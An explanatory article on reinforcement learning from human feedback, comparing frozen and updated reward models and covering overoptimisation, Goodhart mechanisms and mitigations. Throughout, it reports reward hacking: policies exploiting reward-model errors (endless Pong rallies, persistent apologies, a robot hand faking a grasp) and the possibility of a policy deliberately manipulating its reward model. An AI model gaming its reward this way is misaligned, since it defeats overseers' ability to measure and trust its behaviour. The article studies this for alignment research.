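# Updating reward models during training versus keeping them frozen

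## What does it mean to freeze or update a reward model?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the game's own score, but a chatbot's advice about a rental dispute has no built-in score, and paying people to grade every answer in a training run would cost far too much. Developers therefore train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. The model being trained with these rewards is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

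The policy changes at every step of training, and developers decide whether the reward model should change too. A frozen reward model keeps the same parameters, and therefore the same criteria, throughout a run. In periodic retraining, developers pause the policy's training at intervals and retrain the reward model on responses from the current policy. In continuous co-training, they alternate between updating the policy and updating the reward model, every step or every few steps.

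### One round of training on human feedback

The standard recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for InstructGPT. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote examples of good answers and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Until then, GPT-3 had learned only to continue text. The fine-tuned model then wrote several responses to the same prompt, and a labeller ranked four to nine of them. Each ranking can be split into comparisons between two responses, which gives six comparisons for a ranking of four and 36 for a ranking of nine.

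The reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Labellers supply only choices, so something has to connect choices to numbers. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that labellers will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss on each pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B. *Deep Reinforcement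 Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference data can determine only the differences between scores, so the overall level is arbitrary. A retrained reward model may therefore score everything higher or lower without ranking anything differently, and a jump in average reward after retraining means little until someone sets a common scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by normalising the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs.

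Reward models predict people's preferences fairly well but imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so on familiar kinds of response the reward models did nearly as well as a second person would.

In the last step the policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes responses, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm maximises the score minus a penalty:

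R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the policy, and π_ref a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model. β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the reference to write some response, the logarithm of that ratio is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses about 0.3 points. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance, which measures how far training has moved the policy from the reference. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training.

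Two algorithms for changing the policy recur in this literature. The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), was introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It makes an action more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse. An additional "value model", often as large as the policy, estimates what to expect. PPO also clips each update, so once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, typically 20%, there is no benefit to moving it further in that direction.

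Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of sixteen responses earn 1 and the rest earn 0, their normalised scores are about +1.7 and −0.6. Raising every reward in the group by the same amount doesn't change these scores.

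### Training against an answer checker

For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports reasoning training of this kind. The reward for its first model, R1-Zero, combined correctness with a check that the response followed a prescribed format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

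DeepSeek's researchers kept learned reward models out of this stage because they had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, and because retraining the models would have required a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. Since they saw problems with both freezing and updating, they chose tasks that didn't need a learned reward model.

Checkers can replace a learned reward model only where someone already has the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many checkers score only the end of a solution, which gives the policy little guidance about the steps in between. Learned reward models can address both problems. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, and a process reward model scores each step. DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for general questions when training the full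 R1 model. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses.

Answer checkers and human judgement both matter for updating because they are outside checks, meaning sources of correct labels that neither the policy nor the reward model produces.

### Telling a high score from a good answer

Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games from comparisons between short clips of play. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

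The trouble came from distribution shift, the growing difference between the responses a reward model learned from and those it now has to score. As a policy improves, it produces responses that its earlier versions never did. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues trace the resulting errors to limited feedback in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). A reward model learns from a tiny sample of possible responses and has to extrapolate to all the others, so it scores some of them wrongly, and the scores don't show which ones.

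If training continues long enough, the score can keep rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime where more proxy reward strictly means less true reward, and uses "reward hacking" as a synonym. The two terms are worth distinguishing because overoptimisation is a relation between average proxy reward and average true reward, and a policy may hack the reward in a few responses while its average quality is still rising.

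Detecting overoptimisation requires measuring real quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model taken from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and used those labels to train and validate smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a small model and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold model's score is the gold reward. Using both scores, they could chart how the gold reward first rises and later falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

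Much of the evidence on freezing and updating comes from this method, so its limits carry over. The gold model always labels the response it scores higher as better, so its labels are consistent, while human labellers disagree about a quarter of the time. It is also a neural network that makes errors, and a policy could score well on it and still annoy people. These experiments measure how well a reward model tracks the gold model, not how good the gold model's labels are. The models trained can also be small. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied repeated retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, but its policy had only 410 million parameters and its reward models 70 or 160 million.

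### How freezing became common

The early work updated the reward model during training. In Christiano and colleagues' system, people compared clips of the policy's recent behaviour while it continued to act, and the reward model was continually refitted to all the comparisons so far. After results like the one on Pong, they concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models and compared retraining the reward model 19 times after its initial training with training it only once, on the original model's outputs. Training it once made the process much simpler to run. Stiennon and colleagues then sent labellers large batches of comparisons and retrained the reward model on everything collected up to that point. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues noted that this cycle could repeat indefinitely,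 but most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Many later language-model pipelines trained the reward model once and then froze it.

Convenience probably explains much of this. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips. Comparing two long written answers takes longer, and a training run waiting for labellers leaves expensive hardware idle. Retraining continued, though. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO because an old reward model "may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy model", and Wolf and colleagues describe repeated rounds of RLHF as widespread in industry.

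The words "online" and "offline" cause confusion in this literature. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), offline RLHF uses only preference data collected in advance, and online RLHF collects more during training. Ziegler and colleagues use the words in much the same way. Stiennon and colleagues call their method offline, but they kept retraining on new batches, so it is periodic retraining. A policy trained against a frozen reward model still generates new responses at every step, although the scoring stays fixed.

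### What "update" can refer to

Updating the reward during training can mean several different things. A team can train the reward model on new comparisons, which changes its weights. It can leave the weights alone and rewrite the rubric, the written list of criteria by which a model grades a response. Or it can change how several rewards combine. For example, the second reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but the researchers used the reward models for general questions only in the last 400, because they found that longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking. This changed what the policy was rewarded for partway through the run without retraining a reward model.

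| Choice | Main options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights, training data, rubric, or the mix of rewards | *DeepSeek-R1*: preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
| How often | Never, at intervals, or alongside the policy | Ziegler and colleagues: 19 retrainings in one run |
| Who or what labels new data | People, an answer checker, or a model | Wolf and colleagues: a gold model in place of people |
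| What happens to old data | Discard it, keep all of it, or keep a sample | *DeepSeekMath*: 10% historical data in each retraining |
| Where the policy resumes | From its latest version, from the fine-tuned model, or in between | Wolf and colleagues: all three compared |
| Where the KL penalty measures from | A fixed reference or a recent policy | *DeepSeek-R1*: a new reference every 400 steps |

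The source of the labels probably matters most. New human judgements add information the system did not have, while labels from a model may only repeat what the system already contains, including its mistakes. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model is an intermediate case. Its labels came from DeepSeek-V3, a relative of the policy, which judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled. An update can correct a reward or move it away from what people want, which is called reward drift, and the size of the change is not enough to tell which has happened.

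After each retraining of the reward model, developers can restart the policy from the fine-tuned model or continue from its latest version. Restarting removes any bad habits learned from the previous reward model, but wastes the computation used to train the policy. Continuing keeps the benefit of that computation, along with the bad habits. Wolf and colleagues also tested a compromise that averages the weights of earlier and later policies.

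The reference model for the KL penalty can also be frozen or updated. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a new reference every 400, so the penalty limited only how far the policy had moved since the last reset, and the total distance could keep growing. This is fairly safe with an answer checker, since a correct answer remains correct however unusual the rest of the response is. Resetting the reference would remove much of a frozen reward model's protection, because the penalty would no longer keep the policy near the responses the reward model had learned from. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on the policy's new outputs each time it resets the reference.

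## Why does a frozen reward model fail as training goes on?

A frozen reward model never changes, but distribution shift can still make it less accurate as training goes on.

### How training finds the errors

A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses learns to rank the common kinds well. Mistakes on rare kinds barely affect its average loss, so many of these mistakes remain. During reinforcement learning, some responses score highly because they are good, and others because the reward model overrates them. The training algorithm receives only the score, so it reinforces both. The overrated responses become more common, but a frozen reward model isn't retrained on them, so it keeps overrating them.

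For a reward with a KL penalty, there is an exact formula for the policy that training would reach if it ran perfectly:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows exponentially with its score r. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. If the penalty strength β is 0.1 and the reward model wrongly scores one kind of response a point above everything else, tilting multiplies the odds of that kind by e^10, or about 22,000. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs would then make up about 69% of the ideal policy's outputs. A set of 100,000 comparisons between the reference policy's responses would contain only about 20 examples of it.

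A reward model can therefore be very accurate on the starting policy's responses and still produce a bad policy. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces rather than by the usual measures of prediction error.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real training run in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, which kept its reward inflated until the run collapsed.

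### Measuring the rise and fall

The first careful measurement of this process came from the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. They also shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was zero. They found that this formula fits the rise and fall of the gold reward:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

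Here d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors drag it down later. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

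| d | KL distance (d²) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

The policy performs best at d ≈ 4.5. By d ≈ 12.2 it is no better than it was before training, and beyond that it is worse. The proxy reward does not show this decline because it is still rising.

The peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a small change in β makes a large difference. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Gao and colleagues could use the same α for reward models of every size, but β fell smoothly as the models got larger. Larger frozen reward models therefore fail later, at least over the sizes tested.

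More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made almost no difference, whereas using 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the results. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL distance, although the larger one started from a higher score and gained less.

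Policies trained with and without the KL penalty had about the same gold reward at any given KL distance. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The same rise and fall appears without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a policy generates n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − βd), to results for n up to 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment with n up to 60,000, which is good evidence for it. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support, because they chose it by trying several shapes, and it can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

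The smooth curve emerges only after averaging over many prompts, so nobody can judge the state of a training run from a few responses. In one of their examples, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. With n = 100, the top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris, and it scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. With n = 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and the gold score rose again to 0.55.

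A similar curve appears in training that has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well. Policies with a loose limit on KL distance often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse.

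DPO's hump-shaped curve complicates the explanation based on distribution shift. No reward model scores the policy's new responses during DPO training, so errors in such scores can't mislead the policy. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that the causes may differ, and point out that a fixed set of comparisons leaves much of a DPO policy's behaviour undetermined. A hump-shaped curve is therefore consistent with a frozen reward model failing on unfamiliar responses, but doesn't prove it.

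### How far more labels can take a frozen model

If the trouble is that the reward model has seen too few kinds of response, the obvious remedy is to collect more comparisons before training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, asks how much this can achieve. It proves that, in a simplified model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most proportional to

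√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL distance the policy may travel and M is the number of comparisons. The idea behind the proof is that M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses. A policy can gain by choosing the best of those, but it knows nothing useful about the rest. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no additional benefit.

If the gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require about a trillion comparisons.

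The paper tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy don't clearly distinguish it from the square root of log M. With either fit, each additional label adds much less to the reward than the one before. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a calculated version of exponential tilting, without training a policy by reinforcement learning.

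The theory also assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. It therefore describes a frozen reward model, and the paper leaves open what happens when developers choose comparisons as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that periodic retraining would raise the final gold reward.

The proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected gold reward, given the comparison data. Unfamiliar responses therefore get an average score. A policy trained on this proxy gets, on average, the gold reward that the proxy predicts, so it gains nothing by moving towards unfamiliar responses. In this idealised setting, limited data makes the gold reward level off. The gold reward can fall only if the proxy gives high scores that the data don't justify.

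### Four ways a proxy can go wrong

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that divides the law into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Gao and colleagues apply all four to reward models.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a basketball coach picks players by height alone, the tallest candidates will usually be good, but not as good as their height suggests. Suppose a proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then choosing responses with a proxy score one point higher raises the expected gold reward by

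variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise)

With variances of 1 and 0.25, the gain is 0.8 points. The gain is always positive, so this kind of noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes responses out of the range in which the proxy and the goal were related. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so well past the point where it helps. Distribution shift explains this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β, and therefore for the fall in the gold reward.

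Causal Goodhart involves a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, for example, but adding words does not make an answer informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

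The claim that noise cannot reverse progress depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and noise, and finds that normally distributed noise does little harm. But if the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme errors are common enough that the very highest proxy scores can go with lower true quality.

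Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty does not remove this danger. When errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from. Loosening the penalty can make the best policy arbitrarily useful if errors are light-tailed. They searched for extreme scores in real reward models and found results consistent with light tails. This supports the extremal explanation of the fall in gold reward but doesn't settle the matter for proxies as small as those in the 2022 experiment.

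### Errors that were in the labels from the start

Some failures have nothing to do with unfamiliar responses. The reward model may predict its labels perfectly, and the labels may be wrong.

Random mistakes are the milder problem. Liu and colleagues describe a common way to model unreliable labellers, which multiplies the difference between two scores by a number that is lower for less reliable people. If one response scores a point higher than the other, a labeller with a multiplier of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a labeller with a multiplier of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Both pick the better response more often than not, so it can be identified with enough labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* replaced its consistent labels with noisy ones, which reversed about a third of them, and the gold reward still grew in much the same way as the number of comparisons increased.

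Systematic mistakes by human judges don't average out. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from early research on human feedback that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. It fooled the people judging it, so a more accurate model of their judgements would have rewarded the trick just as much. Experiments with a gold model cannot detect this kind of failure.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how biases that depend on labellers' state get into a policy. The bias changes their choices, the reward model learns it as a difference in scores, and training amplifies that difference through the same exponential factor as before. Suppose tired labellers favour short answers, and the reward model therefore scores short answers 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the ideal policy's odds of giving the short answer rise by a factor of e²,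 or about 7.4. This would happen even if the policy never produced an unfamiliar response.

Labellers may also want different things. Liu and colleagues note that treating them as one person can bias the reward model, and that developers first have to decide whether to estimate an average preference, the preferences of particular groups, or something else.

Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses can correct errors caused by distribution shift, but if the same labellers make the same systematic mistakes, the retrained model will reproduce those mistakes on the new responses.

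### Why unlimited data might not be enough

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a frozen reward model can fail even when it is trained on unlimited data from the starting policy.

Call the starting policy π₁ and the policy later in training πᵢ. Let L₁(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses written by π₁, and Lᵢ(θ) its average loss on pairs written by πᵢ. Standard training on unlimited data finds the parameters θ° that minimise L₁. To score the current policy's responses, developers would want the parameters θ* that minimise Lᵢ. It follows directly from that definition that

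Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*)

The two sides are generally equal only at the first step, when πᵢ is still π₁. After that, the frozen model is usually not the best available model for the responses it scores. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, meaning it doesn't approach the right value however much data they collect. Policy updates depend on these scores, so they generally point in a somewhat wrong direction.

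The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. For example, suppose the quality of an answer that is x hundred words long is 4x − x², so that quality rises up to 200 words and then falls. Suppose also that the reward model can only represent straight lines, and that the starting policy writes answers of up to 100 words, with all lengths equally common. The best line through those answers rises by 3 points per hundred words. If the policy later writes answers of 250 to 350 words, the best line falls by 2 points per hundred words. Training the reward model on another million short answers would not change the first line, so it would keep rewarding length even where longer answers are worse.

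A model that could represent curves would recover the whole formula from the short answers. So the strength of the argument depends on how well real reward models can represent human preferences. A neural network with billions of parameters is much more flexible than a straight line, which weakens the argument that a frozen model would fail even with unlimited data. But real datasets are limited, and a flexible model trained on few long answers can easily score them wrongly. The finding that larger reward models fail later is consistent with both explanations, limited flexibility and limited data.

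### Reweighting the old labels

The usual way to correct for distribution shift is to collect new labels. Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair of responses a and b is

w = [πᵢ(a) × πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) × π₁(b)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write response a, and twice as likely to write response b, the pair gets six times the weight. With enough data, training on the reweighted pairs gives the same result as training on labelled responses from the current policy.

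A few pairs with large weights can dominate. The paper's bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, and one part of the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight becomes ten times bigger, keeping that part the same requires a hundred times as many comparisons.

The method worked well in a small test where the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a tiny neural network. The true reward first improved and then declined when the reward model was frozen, but with two rounds of reweighting, the policy got close to the best possible result.

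For language models, they used the TL;DR task of summarising Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 278,496 pairs of summaries and also judged how often the trained policy's summaries beat the reference summaries. They paused training after every 100,000 samples and retrained the reward model on the reweighted labels. They also restarted the value model that PPO uses and made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty.

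With Pythia 1B, a small open model, the win rate rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three random seeds. With Pythia 2.8B it rose from 47.3% to 75.4%, and with Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 80.5% to 89.6%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three points. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The extra reward model training made the Pythia 1B run about a fifth longer. Retraining much more often gave worse results, which Ackermann and colleagues attribute to the value model being temporarily inaccurate after each restart.

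They also compared their method with an earlier one that retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses, using labels the system produces itself. The earlier method groups the responses to a prompt by meaning and labels a response from the largest group as preferred. Its average win rate was 57.1%, lower than ordinary PPO's, and varied widely between seeds.

These results could suggest that correcting the reward model solves the problem. But the method changes several things at once, so the paper also tested some of the changes separately. These runs used Pythia 1B with one random seed:

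| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model restarted | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gives 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained, or about two-thirds. This is surprising if the fixed reference is there to protect the policy from the reward model's errors. The most likely explanation is that the frozen reward model could still improve the policy, but the KL penalty in the ordinary PPO run was too strict to let the policy move far enough to benefit. In a separate test, weakening the penalty also improved ordinary PPO, though not to the level of the full method.

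That leaves 4.2 points for everything else. In the main experiment, win rates for the same method varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points, so a 4.2-point difference from one seed is weak evidence.

The weights were also almost equal. To stop a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power η = 0.001. A pair that had become a million times as likely would count only 1.4% more than before, and a second adjustment in the main experiments limited any increase to about 0.2%. Even a pair that had become e^100 times less likely would keep about 90% of its weight. The paper compares using this power to averaging the change in probability over the tokens of a response, but averaging over its chatbot responses of 106 tokens would require a power of nearly 0.01.

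Larger values of η made no consistent difference. With two stages, the win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for ordinary PPO. If the weights accounted for most of this improvement, one would expect a clearer pattern across values of η.

The paper doesn't report the most informative comparison, which is to retrain the reward model with all weights equal to 1 and keep everything else the same. A retrained reward model might help simply because it makes different mistakes, so the ones the policy learned to exploit no longer earn high reward. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the whole procedure beats ordinary PPO, but it provides little evidence that correcting for distribution shift is the reason.

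### Frozen scorers that stayed accurate

A frozen scorer does not always fail as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model using a judge's estimate of the probability that each answer was correct, and compared the estimates with an answer key withheld from the judge. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to get inflated scores. However, the run was short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

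Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, ran a longer test in mathematics. They took a value model from a PPO run that had used an answer checker, froze it, and used its prediction of success as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Among equally correct answers to the same problem, the value model gave longer ones lower scores. When they used its raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning. When they corrected for length but kept a continuous score, the policy at first did better than one trained with the answer checker, then lost its advantage.

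Li and colleagues succeeded when they corrected the score for length and then converted it to pass or fail, using a threshold set with 512 checked answers. Once an answer passed, a higher score brought no extra reward. The policy then matched one trained with the checker over 300 steps, without a KL penalty. Conditions were favourable, though, because the value model had learned from about 560,000 checked answers, including some from a slightly later version of the policy than the one it went on to train, and frozen graders have collapsed in other mathematics training. But the value model was frozen in all these runs, and whether the policy could exploit it depended on how Li and colleagues turned its score into a reward.

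## How far can a frozen reward model be made to last?

Freezing has practical advantages, and researchers have found several ways to keep a frozen reward model useful for longer. Some delay failure by limiting how far the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, and others remove some of those errors.

### Why developers freeze the reward model

A frozen reward model does not change during training, so what developers learn by testing it beforehand stays true of it for the whole run. They can measure its accuracy on new comparisons, check whether it favours long answers, and search for nonsense that it scores highly. But they can only test it on responses that already exist, and the policy will write new ones during training.

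Reward curves are also easier to read with a frozen reward model. The scoring does not change, so a rise in the average reward must come from changes in the policy's responses.

A fixed reward makes runs easier to repeat and compare. Li and colleagues trained three policies against the same frozen value model with the same settings, and their best scores on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition ranged from 24.6% to 26.2%. If each run had also produced its own reward model, differences between those models could have added to the variation.

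Updating a reward model also takes more resources. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) note in *WARM* that labelling the policy's new responses can make a reward model more reliable, but requires a continuous supply of human labels and computation. When Li and colleagues froze the value model that PPO normally trains alongside the policy, each training step took 421 seconds instead of 582, and each GPU needed 9.4 GB less memory.

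Freezing also prevents some new errors. Careless labels collected during training can't change a frozen reward model, and neither can the policy, whereas an updated reward model learns from responses the policy wrote.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The simplest way to keep a frozen reward model useful for longer is to stop training before the policy has moved too far. In the gold-model experiment by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping, although the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance.

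Both methods delay the failure without correcting any of the reward model's errors. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward. A strict limit also prevents real improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues measured this loss of improvement in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After they deliberately reversed a quarter of the training labels, a policy trained against a single reward model needed a penalty strength of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which made its final gold reward much lower.

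Early stopping also requires knowing when to stop, which the proxy reward doesn't show because it keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. The policy's internal activations may provide a warning. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compares activations for eight responses that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences. Sixteen responses are too few to show how reliable the warning would be.

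Another approach restricts the direction in which training changes the policy. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. They tested this on mathematics problems, using a fixed reward with a deliberate loophole rather than a learned reward model.

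With ordinary training, the policy was exploiting the loophole almost fully within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.51 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data. When updates could follow only one direction, the policy did not reach that level of exploitation within 400 steps. With five or ten directions, it took about 200 steps to get there. The true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53 in all three cases, but the batch sizes imply that two passes took only about 190 steps, so the measurements for five and ten directions came just before the policy was exploiting the loophole almost fully. Exploiting the loophole still earned as much reward as before, so this method also delays the failure.

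### How DeepSeek rationed its reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* kept learned reward models out of reasoning training because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. Where it did use them, it limited both what they scored and how long the policy trained on them.

*Nature* published the work in 2025. The press notice from Nature Asia (2025) emphasises that pure reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning and reduced the need for human input. That description fits R1-Zero better than the full R1 model, which also trained on scores from learned reward models.

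To train the helpfulness model, the developers kept only pairs of responses whose average scores from DeepSeek-V3 differed by more than 1. They also made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that the model would be less likely to learn to favor longer responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary that the user would read, which limited the model's influence on the reasoning that came before. The safety model scored the whole response, because harmful material could appear anywhere.

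Restricting preference rewards to the last 400 steps of training amounts to early stopping applied to one part of the reward. It avoids retraining the reward model, but the right number of steps probably depends on that model, the prompts and the learning rate, so other developers can't simply copy the 400-step figure.

### Combining several reward models

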